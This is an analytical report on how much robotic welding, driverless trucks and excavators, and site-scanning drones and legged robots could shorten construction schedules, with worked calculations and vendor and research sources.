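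*How Mechanized Welding Cuts 72-Inch Pipe Execution Time by Up to 75%*, an article by the vendor BUG-O, describes a joint in a steel pipe six feet across with a half-inch wall. These dimensions imply a groove that holds about nine pounds of weld metal. Filling it at 4.5 pounds an hour takes two hours of welding. If the arc is on 25% of the time, the joint takes an eight-hour shift.

| Change | Welding | Everything else | Total |
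|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 hours | 6 hours | 8 hours |
| A robot welds twice as fast | 1 hour | 6 hours | 7 hours |
| The other work takes half as long | 2 hours | 3 hours | 5 hours |
| Both | 1 hour | 3 hours | 4 hours |

Welding accounts for 25% of the total, so doubling the welding speed would cut the total by 12.5%, and even instant welding would cut it by only 25%. Halving the other work would cut it by 37.5%, three times as much as doubling the welding speed.

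A machine that deposits metal more slowly than a human welder can still deposit more over a shift, because it spends more of the time welding. The undated *Welding Comparison Chart* lists a deposition rate of 3 to 5 pounds an hour and an arc-on time of 15% for manual pipe welding. For an automatic machine that circles the pipe, it lists 0.75 to 1.5 pounds an hour and 80%. At those arc-on times, a person welding at 4 pounds an hour would average 0.6 pounds per hour of the shift, and a machine welding at 1 pound an hour would average 0.8. However, the chart reads like sales material and leaves out preparation, fit-up and testing, so 80% is too high for a whole shift.

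Faster welding is worth more where other workers have to wait for the welders. At Farmer & Irwin, the fitters prepared pipe faster than the welders could join it, and then stood idle. Speeding up the welders would have made the fitters more productive too, until the fitters became the bottleneck.

### Pipelines

On a long pipeline, the crew slides a clamp inside the pipe that expands to hold the new length in line with the last one. Some of these clamps also weld, such as one from the pipeline equipment maker CRC-Evans, which lays the first, or root, pass from the inside with several welding heads. An operator controls it from the end of a rod 40 or 80 feet long. Other heads then travel around the outside on a steel band and fill the groove. The crews work like a moving assembly line, with each station adding its passes and then moving to the next joint.

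The root pass can be very quick. Serimax's *Internax* (2026) describes a clamp that presses the pipe ends back into round and carries up to eight welding heads, each welding up to 80 centimeters a minute. A 48-inch pipe is about 3.8 meters around, so eight heads at top speed would close it in about 36 seconds. The crew will usually take longer to bring up and align the next pipe.

Murphy Bros., an American contractor, averaged 170 joints a day on a 155-mile gas pipeline, according to *Men and Machines Set New US Pipeline Productivity, Quality Records*, published by the welding equipment maker MillerWelds. That is one joint every three and a half minutes in a ten-hour day. The repair rate was 4.5% over the whole project, or about eight welds a day, and 3.0% in the last month.

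Those results are not obviously better than good manual work, although MillerWelds calls them the best any American project had achieved. EPCLand, an engineering website, gives typical repair rates of 3% to 7% for manual welding and 0.5% to 2% for mechanized welding. Murphy's average falls within the manual range, and the improvement in the last month suggests that the crew's experience mattered as well as the machine. The two ranges may also count different flaws, because inspectors typically use X-rays on manual welds and automated ultrasound on mechanized ones. The gain in speed is clearer. EPCLand says that mechanized welding can cut welding time per joint by 60% on a 48-inch high-strength steel pipeline.

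Pipelines suit these machines because the same joint recurs thousands of times in open country. EWI, an American welding research organization, put the cost of two single-torch systems at about $505,000 and of one laser system at about $1 million. It concludes that whether the equipment is worth its cost depends on the pipe's material, wall thickness and total length. Magnatech's *Mechanized Pipeline Welding* adds that internal welders need a special groove, pipe wider than 20 inches, and pipe ends sized precisely at the mill. The crew has to cut out a defective root pass.

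Welders still work by hand on steep slopes and at tie-ins, where two finished stretches of pipeline meet. Much of the pipework in a factory is more like a tie-in than a pipeline, with short runs, bends and valves, and often a wall a few inches away.

### Steel columns on Japanese sites

Reiichi Suzuki writes in *Kobelco Group's Welding Technologies for Architectural Steel Frames* that Japanese steel fabricators have used robots in their plants for decades, and that some of the robots now weld around the clock. On site, workers fix a rail around the column, and two robots usually travel along it on opposite sides so that the heat does not pull the column out of line. Each robot measures the groove, and its software sets the number of passes, the current and the speed.

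As early as 1999, Oki, Ito and colleagues reported in *Application of a Column-Field-Welding Robot* that they had used such a pair on a building project. In *Development of New Control System of Plumbing Accuracy in Steel Work*, Nisita, Suzuki and Isikawa (2004) describe having to develop a more precise way of erecting the steel, because the robots could tolerate only small variations in the gap.

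Shimizu, a large Japanese contractor, built more than a dozen kinds of robot in the 1990s, tried them on two projects and never used them again. The robots needed attendants, and people had to redo too much of the robots' work (Indo and Sakamoto, 2018, *Next-Generation Building Production System*). Other Japanese builders had similar trouble. According to Construction Physics, more than 100 types of single-task robot existed by the 1990s, and many worked quickly once running but took a long time to set up and take down.

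Shimizu's newer Robo-Welder needs less attention. The operator enters the column width, plate thickness and groove height, and two robots do the rest, avoiding the temporary brackets. The system was in use on a hotel in Osaka by the end of 2018, according to Bihar Prabha's *Shimizu Corporation introduces robots for construction* (2018).

Before that job, Indo and Sakamoto, both Shimizu executives, estimated that the robot would cut the labor of welding columns in a 30-story tower by 79%, or 1,150 person-days. The whole tower takes about 540,000 person-days, so column welding is only about 0.3% of the labor. Shimizu expected its welding, ceiling and material-carrying robots together to save just 1.1% of the tower's labor.

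Obayashi, another contractor, has robots that weld the undersides of beams, and one operator can run several at once, according to *On-Site Overhead Robot Welding* (2018) by Nikkenren, the Japanese contractors' federation. Overhead welding exhausts people but is no harder for a robot than welding in other positions. Welding from below also removes the need for small notches in the beam, where cracks can start in an earthquake.

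A third contractor, Taisei, published a trial in *Automation of On-Site Steel Welding and Its Challenges* (Umetsu, 2019), in which one operator welded five column joints with two robots. They finished 1 to 1.2 columns per 6.5-hour working day, but Umetsu calculated that they would need to finish at least two to match people with hand-held torches. Preparation alone took 40 to 120 minutes per column. By the end of the trial, practice had cut about 50 minutes from the welding stage and about 30 minutes from measuring the groove.

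All of the roughly 450 meters of weld passed inspection. Umetsu also tested the robots on a larger, thicker column, where each robot more than matched manual welding. Setup takes about as long for a thin column as for a thick one, so it takes a smaller share of the total time when the weld is long.

Kajima, which built TSMC's Kumamoto fab, had a similar experience on its first five robot-welding jobs. *Development and Application of Robot Welding on Building Sites* (Endo, 2017) reports that output rose from about 20 to 70 meters a day, mainly because the crews simplified the order of work, placed their tools better and improved the procedure at the columns' corners. They also planned the day around the robot's runs, which they could not interrupt for lunch. In ultrasonic tests, 99.2% of the welds passed. Wind caused most of the failures by disturbing the gas that shields the molten metal.

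Kajima's newer robot removes its own slag by swapping the welding torch for a small chisel, so the welders don't have to stay with it. By 2024 Kajima had used successive versions on four sites, and all the welds passed inspection (Mizutani, Yokoyama and Kikuchi, *Development of a Manipulator-Type Steel Welding Robot*, 2024). Two people could move its wind shelter to the next column in about 30 minutes. Setting up and removing the robot takes two people half a day, according to *Manipulator-Type Field Welding Robot* (2025) in the trade journal *Kensetsu Kikai Seko*.

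Mizutani and colleagues give an example of how Kajima might run several robots. Two welders take four days to finish a very large column by hand. If they instead looked after five robots that together finished one column a day, each column would take a quarter of the labor. But each robot would spend about five days on a column, so the crew waiting for a particular column may wait just as long. Kajima could shorten that wait by running the robots at night. Running several robots is still only a plan, because the two welders in the site trial ran a single robot.

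Column robots would do little for Micron's plant near Syracuse, where the frames are precast concrete.

### Orbital welding of process pipes

Process piping carries gases, chemicals and very pure water to the production machines. Crews already join small stainless tubes by orbital welding, in which a tungsten electrode circles the joint and melts the two ends together, often without adding metal. The aerospace and nuclear industries developed the method in the early 1960s, according to *Adaptive Orbital Pipe Welding* (Latifi, 2012).

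The worker clamps a welding head around the tube and chooses a program. The machine then adjusts the current and speed as the electrode moves, because the tube heats up and the molten metal sags differently at the top, sides and bottom. The *Technical description of the Polysoude P4 Orbital Welding Machine*, from the European Union's fusion energy agency, F4E, describes a typical controller, which controls the torch's rotation, the gas supply and any wire feed, and prints a record of the weld.

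Orbital welding is standard in high-purity work because it makes consistently smooth joints. A rough spot inside a gas line can trap moisture or shed particles, which could ruin chips downstream. A skilled welder can make an excellent joint by hand, but the work requires thousands of them with almost no variation.

People still do nearly all the work before and after the weld. They measure the route, cut the tube, square off its ends and clean them, then hang the tube from its supports and line up the joint. Before welding can start, they must purge the tube, filling it with argon to drive out the air so that the hot steel does not oxidize. After welding, they inspect the joint, often with a tiny camera inside the tube.

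The welding head also has to fit around the tube, so a neighboring pipe can block it from a joint that a person could reach with a hand torch. Crews can sometimes avoid this by welding a section on a bench and then installing it whole.

On thick pipe, the method's main weakness has been its low deposition rate. Narrower grooves and preheated filler wire have reduced this problem, according to *Automatic hot wire GTA welding of pipe offers speed and increased deposition*. Thin tubes need little weld metal, so the larger time savings have to come from other steps. TIP TIG, for example, sells a clamp that aligns and purges a pipe in one operation, though only for pipes at least four inches across.

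A robot that could cut, carry, align and purge tubes would help far more than a faster orbital welder. It would also have to judge where the tool and the wall actually are, as pipefitters do now. Until such robots exist, contractors can get part of the gain by making more of the joints in a shop, where the pipe is easy to reach and machines can run all night.

### Cameras, lasers and learned skills

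Cameras and laser scanners let a robot weld a joint that differs from the drawing. This too began long before the current wave of AI. *Development of a Fully-Mechanized Welding Robot System on Construction Site*, by Koyama, Wada and colleagues, describes an older robot that measured the groove with lasers. Recent work has made the equipment lighter and better at welding awkward shapes.

Square steel columns have rounded corners, and the curve is wider in thicker steel. Contractors have therefore needed a different rail for each thickness to keep the welding robot's torch at the right angle. *New Control Method of Automatic Horizontal Column Joint Welding at Construction Sites* (Suzuki, Kawata and colleagues, 2025) describes software that turns the torch and changes the robot's speed as it rounds the corner, so two kinds of rail can cover all the suitable thicknesses of a given column size.

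They tested the method in a laboratory and then used it for part of a column joint on a real building site. That part passed inspection without grinding, while the corners welded with the older method needed touching up. The comparison is encouraging but covers only one column. With a new fixture, workers also needed four supports instead of eight to position the rail, which may save as much time as the better control.

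Other welding robots have been used only indoors. Fraunhofer IPA's *Automatic multi-layer welding on construction sites* describes a mobile robot for the contractor Takenaka that finds the column with a laser scanner and plans its own movements, but the welding tests took place in a laboratory. Kawasaki Robotics' *Robotic welding and machining automation for large steel structures* covers one-off steel structures, which are closer to construction than car bodies are, but the robot works in a fabrication shop. Nippon Steel's portable column robot, which is in production, measures the groove with a laser and a camera.

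The robots that detect the joint have not necessarily learned to weld from examples. Kajima's software calculates its settings with rules based on the know-how of skilled welders. According to DECN's *Shimizu Corp. to Full-Scale Implementation of Physical AI*, Shimizu is now testing arms that learned by imitating people, but for painting rather than welding. The test sites include Japan's future tallest building.

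Reiichi Suzuki, whose employer sells both welding robots and welder training, wrote in July 2026 that fully robotizing steel-frame welding "is not realistic" and that manual welding will always be necessary. That is reasonable for current machines, but manual welding may not always be necessary, because better AI could take over much of the judgment that odd joints require.

### Qualifying a new machine

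Before a contractor can start using a new welding robot, welding codes require a written procedure that sets out the metal, its thickness, the filler, the preheat and the electrical settings. The contractor usually proves the procedure by welding a sample, which a laboratory then bends or pulls apart. The person doing the work has to pass a separate test, as a welder or as a machine operator.

The codes list "essential variables," changes that require a new procedure test. The three main American codes differ on what a switch from manual to machine welding involves:

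- Section IX of the ASME boiler code, which also governs most process piping, does not generally require a new procedure test if the welding process and the other essential variables stay the same. The contractor still has to revise the written procedure and qualify the operator. A different process, such as wire welding instead of stick welding, does need a new test.
- API 1104, the pipeline code, treats the switch itself as an essential variable, so the contractor has to qualify a new procedure.
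- AWS D1.1, for structural steel, exempts some well-proven combinations of joint and process from procedure testing. Operators still have to qualify.

Different metals can also need separate tests. When EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, developed settings for pipe welding under Section IX, it qualified them for carbon steel, stainless steel and a chromium-molybdenum alloy.

Japan also approves each model of welding robot and separately certifies the operator, according to Nikkenren's *Steelwork Q&A* (2011). The standard approval covers common grades of steel. Nikkenren's *Steelwork Q&A* (2021) explains that stronger grades need an individual application, and that a robot without one may have to pass a test for the project. Umetsu recommends a full rehearsal under actual job conditions, at least until the robots have a longer record.

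Qualifying people to operate welding robots need not take very long, which would help a builder short of welders. Kajima found no suitable public test for operating the robots on site, so it adapted one from factory work. Its first four trainees were site managers in their twenties with no special background in welding. They learned basic welding before starting robot training. All four passed the test, and Kajima began using robots on site about three months after the robot training started.

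Robots that adjust their own settings make qualification more complicated. The software can vary the current and speed only within the range the procedure allows, and a change beyond an essential limit requires another test. A contractor could use the same procedure for a hundred identical robots, but would have to test each of a hundred human welders.

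## Driverless haul trucks and excavators

Before any of this welding can start, crews have to clear and level the site and dig the foundations. Driverless machines have been moving earth and rock commercially since 2008, but almost entirely in mines.

### Driverless trucks in mines

In a surface mine, trucks carry rock from a shovel to a crusher or dump along the same few roads, day and night for years. Driverless trucks follow a digital map of those roads, which the software divides into virtual lanes. Each truck finds its position by satellite navigation, usually with a correction signal that cuts the error to centimeters, and stops if its radar or laser scanners detect something in the way.

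A central dispatch computer tracks every truck. It assigns each one to a shovel, reserves the stretch of road ahead of it and sets which truck goes first at junctions. The mine keeps people on foot out of the area, and any pickup or road grader that enters carries a transmitter so the system can route trucks around it. In most of these mines, a person still operates the shovel.

Komatsu (2026), a Japanese equipment maker, introduced the first commercial driverless haulage system in 2008 and put its 1,000th driverless truck of the largest class to work in April 2026. Its trucks have moved more than 11.5 billion metric tons. That is about 40 million loads at the 1,000th truck's capacity of 290 tons.

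Its American rival Caterpillar took longer to get started. It had two driverless trucks hauling stone in a Texas quarry in the mid-1990s, but commercial-scale use began only in 2012, at the Australian iron ore miner Fortescue, according to Caterpillar (2026). Caterpillar's driverless fleet grew from 100 trucks in 2017 to 690 at the end of 2024, according to International Mining's *Caterpillar sets out to hit over 2,000 autonomous mining trucks by 2030* (2025). That means it doubled about every two and a half years. Caterpillar aims to triple the fleet by 2030, which would be slower growth than in 2017–2024.

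Driverless haul trucks have spread faster in China. By November 2025, EACON, a Chinese company that automates trucks from several makers, had more than 2,000 driverless trucks running there, more than Caterpillar and Komatsu combined. Almost all of them are smaller than the trucks that Caterpillar and Komatsu automate.

The gains per truck are modest. One Caterpillar customer reported a 50% higher top speed but only 11% more production per hour, according to Mining Magazine. The speed-up formula shows how both can be true. If trucks spend 30% of each round trip at top speed and go 1.5 times as fast on that part, the trip takes 0.7 + 0.3/1.5 = 0.9 of the old time, which allows 11% more trips. The rest of the trip goes to loading, dumping, turning and waiting. This calculation is only an illustration, because better dispatching also raises production. The system reduces idle time and bunching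 at the loader, according to ForConstructionPros' *Caterpillar Minestar Command Enables Autonomous Hauling*.

Safety is a stronger selling point. By September 2024, Caterpillar's driverless trucks had hauled 8.6 billion metric tons with no reported injuries, according to the company's *Cat MineStar Command for hauling manages the autonomous ecosystem* (2024).

### Why building sites are harder than mines

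Krishnan points out that a large driverless fleet requires changes to a mine's roads, communications, dispatching, maintenance and safety procedures. If those changes took three months, that would be about 1% of the life of a mine that runs for 20 years, but half the time a contractor has for a six-month digging job.

The map would also keep going out of date. A haul road on a building site may become a foundation pit the following week, and rain can turn a good road into mud. The contractor cannot easily keep people out either, because surveyors, concrete trucks and delivery drivers need to get in while the earthmoving continues.

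Former industrial land and city sites have buried pipes and cables, and records of their locations are often wrong or missing. Crews dig by hand near a suspected gas line because an excavator can quickly cut through it. Open farmland has fewer of these hazards, which is one reason to expect driverless machines there first.

Small firms are as reluctant to buy robots here as in homebuilding. In Cadalyst's *Robots are Coming to a Construction Site Near You!*, Rob Leicht, who studies robotic construction at Penn State, says small trade contractors hesitate to spend six figures on a machine that is still new and largely untried.

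Quarries are somewhere between mines and building sites, and Caterpillar is developing a cheaper and simpler system for them. Its driverless trucks had hauled a million metric tons for the stone producer Luck Stone by July 2025. International Mining reports that Chinese mines have also begun to let driverless trucks mix with ordinary vehicles, relying on collision-avoidance equipment instead of closed zones. If this works well, it will reduce one of the main obstacles to using driverless trucks on building sites.

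### A dam built like a mine

Japan has the best example of a driverless fleet on a construction project. In the early 2020s Kajima used up to 14 automated dump trucks, bulldozers and rollers to build the Naruse Dam in the north of the country. The trucks delivered a mixture of sand, gravel and cement, the bulldozers spread it in flat layers, and the rollers compacted each layer. Three or four people supervised all the machines from a control room.

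By Kajima's own account, its machines did real production work at the dam with far fewer operators than usual. But the dam was unusually suitable for them because the job lasted for years, one contractor controlled the site, and the machines repeated the same few movements on a wide, flat surface that people could stay off.

Komatsu wants to use driverless dump trucks more widely. In September 2025 it announced a program with two partners to automate trucks for Japanese quarries and civil engineering sites, according to Sacra's *Komatsu packages quarry and earthworks autonomy*.

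### Why digging is harder than hauling

A haul truck tries not to touch anything except the road, while an excavator has to push its bucket into the ground without knowing how hard the ground will push back. For a flat blade of width w cutting to depth d, engineers can estimate the resisting force as

F = w × (γd²N₁ + cdN₂ + qdN₃).

γ is the soil's weight per unit volume, c is its cohesion (how strongly the grains stick together) and q is the pressure from any soil piled on the surface. N₁, N₂ and N₃ are numbers that depend on friction and the angle of the blade.

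With nothing piled on top of the soil, the third term is zero. Dry sand has almost no cohesion, so nearly all the force comes from the first term, and doubling the depth of a cut takes about four times the force. In stiff clay the second term dominates, and doubling the depth takes only about twice the force. Cohesion and friction vary across a site and change with moisture, so their values can't be programmed into the machine in advance, and the formula doesn't work at all if the bucket hits a buried boulder.

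The simplest automatic controller moves the bucket along a fixed path. If the soil is harder than expected, the bucket stalls or the machine drags itself forward. A better controller measures the pressure in the hydraulic cylinders, which rises with resistance, and lifts the bucket into a shallower cut when the pressure gets too high. Human operators make much the same correction by feel and by the sound of the engine.

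Newer systems use a learned policy, a neural network that turns sensor readings directly into arm movements. Developers can train the network in simulation by having it dig in thousands of virtual soils and rewarding it for filling the bucket without stalling. Because the soil keeps changing, the network has to learn to adjust to how the arm responds. The Swiss company Gravis Robotics trains its models heavily in simulation, according to *Gravis Robotics has raised a $200M Series A led by SoftBank* (Stanciuc, 2026). This method's weakness is that real soil doesn't always behave like simulated soil.

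Recordings of real digging avoid that problem but cover only the conditions the machines encountered. Bedrock Robotics, a San Francisco startup whose founders include former engineers from the driverless-taxi company Waymo, trained its model on tens of thousands of hours in the field, according to Oitzman (2026), in *Bedrock Robotics’ first operator-free excavator deployments take off*. Experienced operators at the contractor Sundt, who each dig slightly differently, helped train it.

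Each scoop also changes the ground that the machine has to measure for the next one, as MoveTheNeedle.news' *Bedrock Robotics raises $600 million as autonomous excavators enter paid service* (2026) explains. A rough cut tolerates small errors because another machine will smooth it later, but a trench needs the right depth and slope along its whole length, and digging beside a live pipe leaves almost no room for error.

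### Trenches and solar piles

Built Robotics, an American company, sells a kit that turns an ordinary excavator into a trenching robot. The software takes the trench's start, end and dimensions from a drawing or survey points. Nobody needs to sit in the cab, and a supervisor can follow the work on a laptop. Cadalyst describes eight layers of protection, including physical barriers, emergency stops, cameras and a geofence (a virtual boundary the machine must not cross).

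The engineering company Black & Veatch first used the robot to dig 1,000-foot trenches on solar farms, then moved up to 5,000 feet, and then used it throughout a project. Its technology manager, Tyler Parker, called trenching a good fit because it "happens away from critical work." That made it a safe job to learn on, but it also meant that faster trenching was unlikely to help the owner open sooner.

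Built Robotics reports more than 20,000 autonomous hours in total, according to Sacra's *Bedrock main rival to Gravis*, or about what ten people work in a year. Its *Oil & Gas Fuel Your Growth* advertises that contractors use the kit to dig "thousands of miles" of trench. Digging even 2,000 miles in 20,000 hours would mean averaging more than 500 feet an hour, which looks too fast for an excavator, even if it did no other work. Either the total of hours is badly out of date or the mileage is exaggerated to sell the product.

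The company's main business is now driving the steel piles that hold up solar panels. Its chief executive, Noah Ready-Campbell, told theCUBE that on a conventional job a surveyor marks each position, workers with a forklift drop off the piles, a two-person crew drives them in, and somebody measures the result. Built's machines carry the piles, find each position and drive the piles themselves, usually working in pairs. They can handle beams that weigh 800 pounds, which are dangerous for people to work beside.

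Built has made several claims about speed:

- At the launch in 2023, it estimated that its robot and two people could install 300 piles a day, against 100 for a conventional team, according to pv magazine (2023).
- Ready-Campbell later told ENR's *Blattner Picks Autonomous Pile Drivers From Built Robotics for Solar Projects* that the robots had done 2.5 times as much in a week on some projects when they ran 24 hours a day.
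- He told theCUBE in 2026 that a customer's time study had found about twice as many piles per hour of labor.

The weekly figure suggests that the robots got more done by working longer rather than faster. If the ordinary crew worked 50 hours a week, a robot running all 168 hours worked 3.4 times as long. To do 2.5 times the work in that time, it would average about three-quarters of the crew's hourly pace, counting stops for fuel and more piles.

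The time study is the most useful of the three because a customer carried it out, but Ready-Campbell is the only source for the result and didn't name the customer. Simpler machines can save about as much labor. The contractor Mortenson told Cadalyst that its GPS-guided pile drivers, which are only partly automated, need about half the usual workforce.

Built has moved well beyond trials. Blattner, a large solar contractor, plans to use dozens of its robots in the United States and Canada. But solar farms are close to ideal for these robots, as Ready-Campbell says. The largest farm Built has worked on covers about 15 square miles, and a big farm needs hundreds of thousands of nearly identical piles. A fab's foundations are deeper, more varied and much closer together.

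### Excavators with empty cabs

Bedrock has also worked on a project closer to a chip plant, a 130-acre factory site in the American Southwest. During supervised testing there, its excavators dug more than 65,000 cubic yards of earth and rock and loaded it into trucks driven by people, according to ENR's *Bedrock Robotics Excavators Remove 65,000 Cubic Yards of Dirt on Southwest Project*. Sundt, the contractor, planned to move about 700,000 cubic yards in all. Sundt's project manager said Bedrock's machines accounted for about 10% of equipment use.

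In August 2026 Bedrock took the operators out of excavator cabs on projects in Nevada and Texas. Once a site manager sets the plan, the excavators do rough earthwork on their own and signal for remote help if they get stuck. They stop when someone comes too close and restart when the area is clear.

Bedrock said one of the Texas projects involved 1.2 million cubic yards and another several million. The Rundown's *Bedrock’s autonomous excavators target construction’s operator shortage* notes that these figures cover the whole projects, and that Bedrock had not established how much its own machines had moved. The company says the machines are approaching human productivity and rarely need remote help, but no independent party has confirmed either claim.

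Bedrock raised $600 million from investors in October at a valuation of $4.1 billion, more than double what it was in February (Dina, 2026, *Bedrock Robotics raises $600M at a $4.1bn valuation for robot diggers*). Its customers are at least paying for the work, which is better evidence than a demonstration.

In August 2026, Gravis raised $200 million in a round led by the Japanese technology investor SoftBank. Like Bedrock, it adds sensors and software to other companies' excavators, but it offers more levels of automation. The equipment can assist an operator in the cab, take instructions from a tablet, or let one person control several machines by video, according to ifeng's *Masayoshi Son Puts 1.35 Billion Yuan into a Construction Robotics Company* (2026).

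Gravis claims productivity gains of up to 30% over manual operation. Stanciuc reports that Gravis works on four continents but gives no hours or volumes. It isn't clear whether the 30% gain came from a driverless machine or from a person with better tools, which matters to a builder who can't find operators because the tools would still need one.

TerraFirma, a company led by former SpaceX engineers, runs earthmoving machines from a remote command center. It raised $115 million in July, according to *6 contech startups net $234M in recent funding* (Thibault, 2026). Kleiner Perkins, the venture capital firm that led its main funding round, says TerraFirma's projects move about three times as fast as conventional ones and that supervisors check on each machine every 20 minutes. A threefold speedup may be possible for the earthwork, but a whole data center can't be built that much faster unless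 the wiring, cooling and equipment delivery also speed up.

### How much build time earthwork takes

On a large site, a foundation crew can start on the first finished section while excavators dig the next, as with drilling a data center floor. This contradicts Bedrock's argument that concrete, steel, mechanical and electrical work all have to wait until the earthwork is complete. Digging is on the critical path only until the first foundations can start, or if it later falls behind the foundation crew.

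Micron's site near Syracuse gives a rough upper limit on earthwork's share of a fab's construction schedule. Less than six months of site work came before the 39 months in the draft timetable, so earthwork took at most 13% of the total, and less on the longer schedule Micron later adopted. Some of that site work may have been for foundations.

A second estimate comes from the factory site in the Southwest. Suppose the contractor has five large excavators that each load 250 cubic yards an hour. Working 84 hours a week, the schedule that Sundt describes, they would move 700,000 cubic yards in just under seven weeks. With time for rain, breakdowns and compaction, two to three months seems reasonable, which is 8% to 13% of a 24-month build. Flat land needs much less digging, and at Willow Run the roof steel arrived two weeks after groundbreaking.

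About 10% is therefore a fair guess for a typical large plant, with a likely range of 5% to 15%. The speed-up formula then gives these build times for a plant that now takes 24 months:

| Earthwork's share of the critical path | Earthwork twice as fast | Instant earthwork |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23.4 months | 22.8 months |
| 10% | 22.8 months | 21.6 months |
| 15% | 22.2 months | 20.4 months |

The middle column is more realistic. Sundt's crews already work 12 hours a day, seven days a week, so machines digging around the clock at the same pace could at most double the weekly output. More excavators would also help, until they got in each other's way or ran out of trucks to load. Neither longer hours nor more excavators would dry wet clay or get an inspector to test the compacted soil sooner. Fully automating earthwork would therefore probably let a typical plant open one to two months earlier.

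Autonomy could do more to increase the number of plants that builders can start at the same time. Bedrock estimates that an excavator takes five years or more to master, so builders would soon run short of good operators in a sudden construction boom. Software can be copied to a new machine in a day, but the machines are harder to get. Ready-Campbell says Built has a large backlog and can't buy excavators fast enough.

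## Drones and legged robots that track progress

Owners often pay for excavation by volume, so somebody has to measure how much earth the excavators move as they dig. Drones now do this on many sites, and legged robots record the work indoors later in the job. Cynthia Brosque of Stanford told Sukel that many of today's site robots are "basically surveillance technology." Because these drones and legged robots don't build anything, they can shorten a project only if someone uses the information they collect to avoid rework or waiting.

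### Measuring a site from the air

A drone flies back and forth over the site and takes overlapping photographs. Photogrammetry software turns them into a map by finding the same stone or stake in several photographs and calculating where the camera's lines of sight to it cross. Doing this for millions of features produces a point cloud, a set of 3D points on the site's surfaces. A laser scanner makes a point cloud more directly, by measuring how long its light takes to come back.

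The detail in a photograph depends on the drone's height. One pixel covers a patch of ground of width

g = p × h / f,

where p is the width of a pixel on the camera's sensor, h is the height of the flight and f is the focal length of the lens. With pixels 3.3 micrometers wide, a 12-millimeter lens and a height of 60 meters, g is about 1.7 centimeters. That is good enough to measure a heap of soil but not to check the position of an anchor bolt.

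To find the volume of earth moved, the software divides the ground into small squares, multiplies the change in height in each square by its area, and adds the results. Random errors largely cancel out over thousands of squares, but an error that raises the whole survey accumulates. On the 130-acre factory site where Bedrock's excavators worked, a survey that was 3 centimeters too high everywhere would make the volume wrong by about 20,000 cubic yards, or 3% of the 700,000 cubic yards that the contractor planned to move. Surveyors guard against this with control points on the ground or precise satellite positioning on the drone.

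Many contractors use drones for simpler tasks. In *New Survey Shows Just How Dependent Construction Is on Chinese Drones*, Magill (2026) reports on a survey by Associated Builders and Contractors, an American trade association. Of the members who fly drones, 81% use them to monitor progress, 78% for marketing and 50% for inspections and mapping. Only 22% equip their drones with precise satellite positioning, so many of the flights probably produce pictures to look at rather than measurements.

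Drones also photograph roofs and facades that a person could reach only from a lift or scaffold. But once the roof is on, a drone flying outside cannot photograph the mechanical and electrical fit-out or the tool installation, which together take up most of a fab's schedule.

### Walking the inside

Spot, a four-legged robot from the American company Boston Dynamics, can climb stairs and carry a camera or laser scanner. An employee first steers it along a route by remote control and marks where it should take pictures, according to ENR's *Updated Robot Dog Speeds Site Inspections*. Spot then repeats the route on its own, using cameras and a laser scanner to avoid toolboxes, lifts and people, according to Boston Dynamics' *Automated Construction Site Documentation*.

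Turner, the largest American builder by revenue, sends Boston Dynamics' legged robot Spot through data center sites at night, after the crews leave. Each mission takes 15 minutes and saves an employee four to five hours, according to *How Turner Construction Uses Ground Robots to Cut Inspection Time* (2023) by DroneDeploy, which sells the software that plans the routes. Boston Dynamics reports that Pomerleau, a Canadian contractor, spent up to 20 hours a week photographing a single site before it bought a Spot.

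Another contractor, Swinerton, used Spot to scan a four-story building near San Francisco with 197,800 square feet and nearly 300 rooms. The robot took 20 to 60 minutes to scan each floor of about 50,000 square feet, according to Boston Dynamics. Spot runs for about 90 minutes on a battery, so the whole building would take one to three batteries. People had to open the doors, turn on the lights and remove some hazards first. The scans are slightly worse than those from a tripod, because Spot carries the scanner low and its body blocks part of the scanner's view.

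These savings are real but small. A robot that did Turner's 15-minute mission every night would save about 1,500 to 1,800 hours a year, less than one full-time job. At a DPR data center, robots running FieldAI's software walked more than 100 miles, took more than 45,000 photographs and scanned 500,000 square feet of interiors. The coverage was thorough, with about one photograph every 12 feet, but a person walking at Spot's top speed of 1.6 meters a second would cover 100 miles in 28 hours.

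The more frequent scans may be worth more than the hours saved. The contractor Mace went from one manual scan a week to three or more with Spot, according to Equipment World's *How One Construction Contractor Is Using Spot the Robot Dog*. Operators can also control the robot from a distance. LiDAR News' *Robotic Dog in Construction* (2022) describes how BAM Nuttall ran a Spot with a laser scanner over a private 5G network on a 55,176-square-meter site in Shetland.

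All these accounts come from companies that sell or use the robots, or from the trade press. Two researchers at the Technical University of Munich, Vega Torres and Pfitzner (2024), had more trouble when they tested a Go1, a much cheaper robot from the Chinese company Unitree, on a building site of 12,500 square meters. They report in *Investigating Robot Dogs for Construction Monitoring* that they produced a 3D map of the site, but the battery lasted only about 30 minutes in heavy use, compared with the one to 2.5 hours stated by the manufacturer. The robot also could not climb the higher steps, so people had to carry it.

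Spot could have climbed the stairs. Its maker recommends a maximum step height of 22 centimeters, compared with 12 for the Go1, and a standard step is about 19. But in Germany in May 2023, Spot cost at least €75,000, while the simplest Go1 cost €5,600. Vega Torres and Pfitzner suggest putting one cheap robot on each floor. Neither model is waterproof enough for heavy rain, which matters before the roof is finished.

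### From a scan to an alert

Software first has to line up the new scan with the BIM. A common method pairs each scanned point with the nearest surface in the model, then shifts and turns the whole scan to shrink the gaps. It repeats both steps until the fit stops improving.

The next step is to recognize the parts of the building in the scan. Some programs build a new model from the scan alone. Cloud2BIM, which *From Point Clouds to Engineering Models* (2026) uses as a baseline, counts how many points lie at each height, so a floor slab shows up as a sharp peak in the count. It finds walls from horizontal slices through each story and treats rectangular gaps in the walls as doors and windows. For tracking progress, it is easier to start from the BIM and check whether the scan has points where each planned part should be.

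The software can then add up what has been built. *Integrated 4D/5D Digital-Twin Framework for Cost Estimation and Probabilistic Schedule Control* (2025) combined weekly drone photographs and monthly laser scans of a mid-rise building in Texas and compared the measured quantities with the planned ones. It converted the percentage complete into earned value, the budgeted cost of the work done.

Suppose a crew was scheduled to hang 1,000 meters of pipe by Friday, at a budgeted $200 a meter, and the scan finds 800 meters. The planned value is $200,000 and the earned value is $160,000, so the crew is 20% behind and the manager gets an alert. The alert doesn't show whether anyone is waiting for the missing 200 meters. The manager needs the schedule to see that, and some software now updates the schedule from the same data.

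Such percentages can also be too high, because a pipe that has passed its pressure test looks the same as an untested one. A fab has about 100,000 connections to make and check, so a ceiling could look nearly finished months before the tools can run.

### Where recognition fails

According to *Agent2BIM* (2026), pipes, ducts and cables are the hardest systems to recognize because they are packed together and often differ from the design. They are also the systems a fab builder most needs to track.

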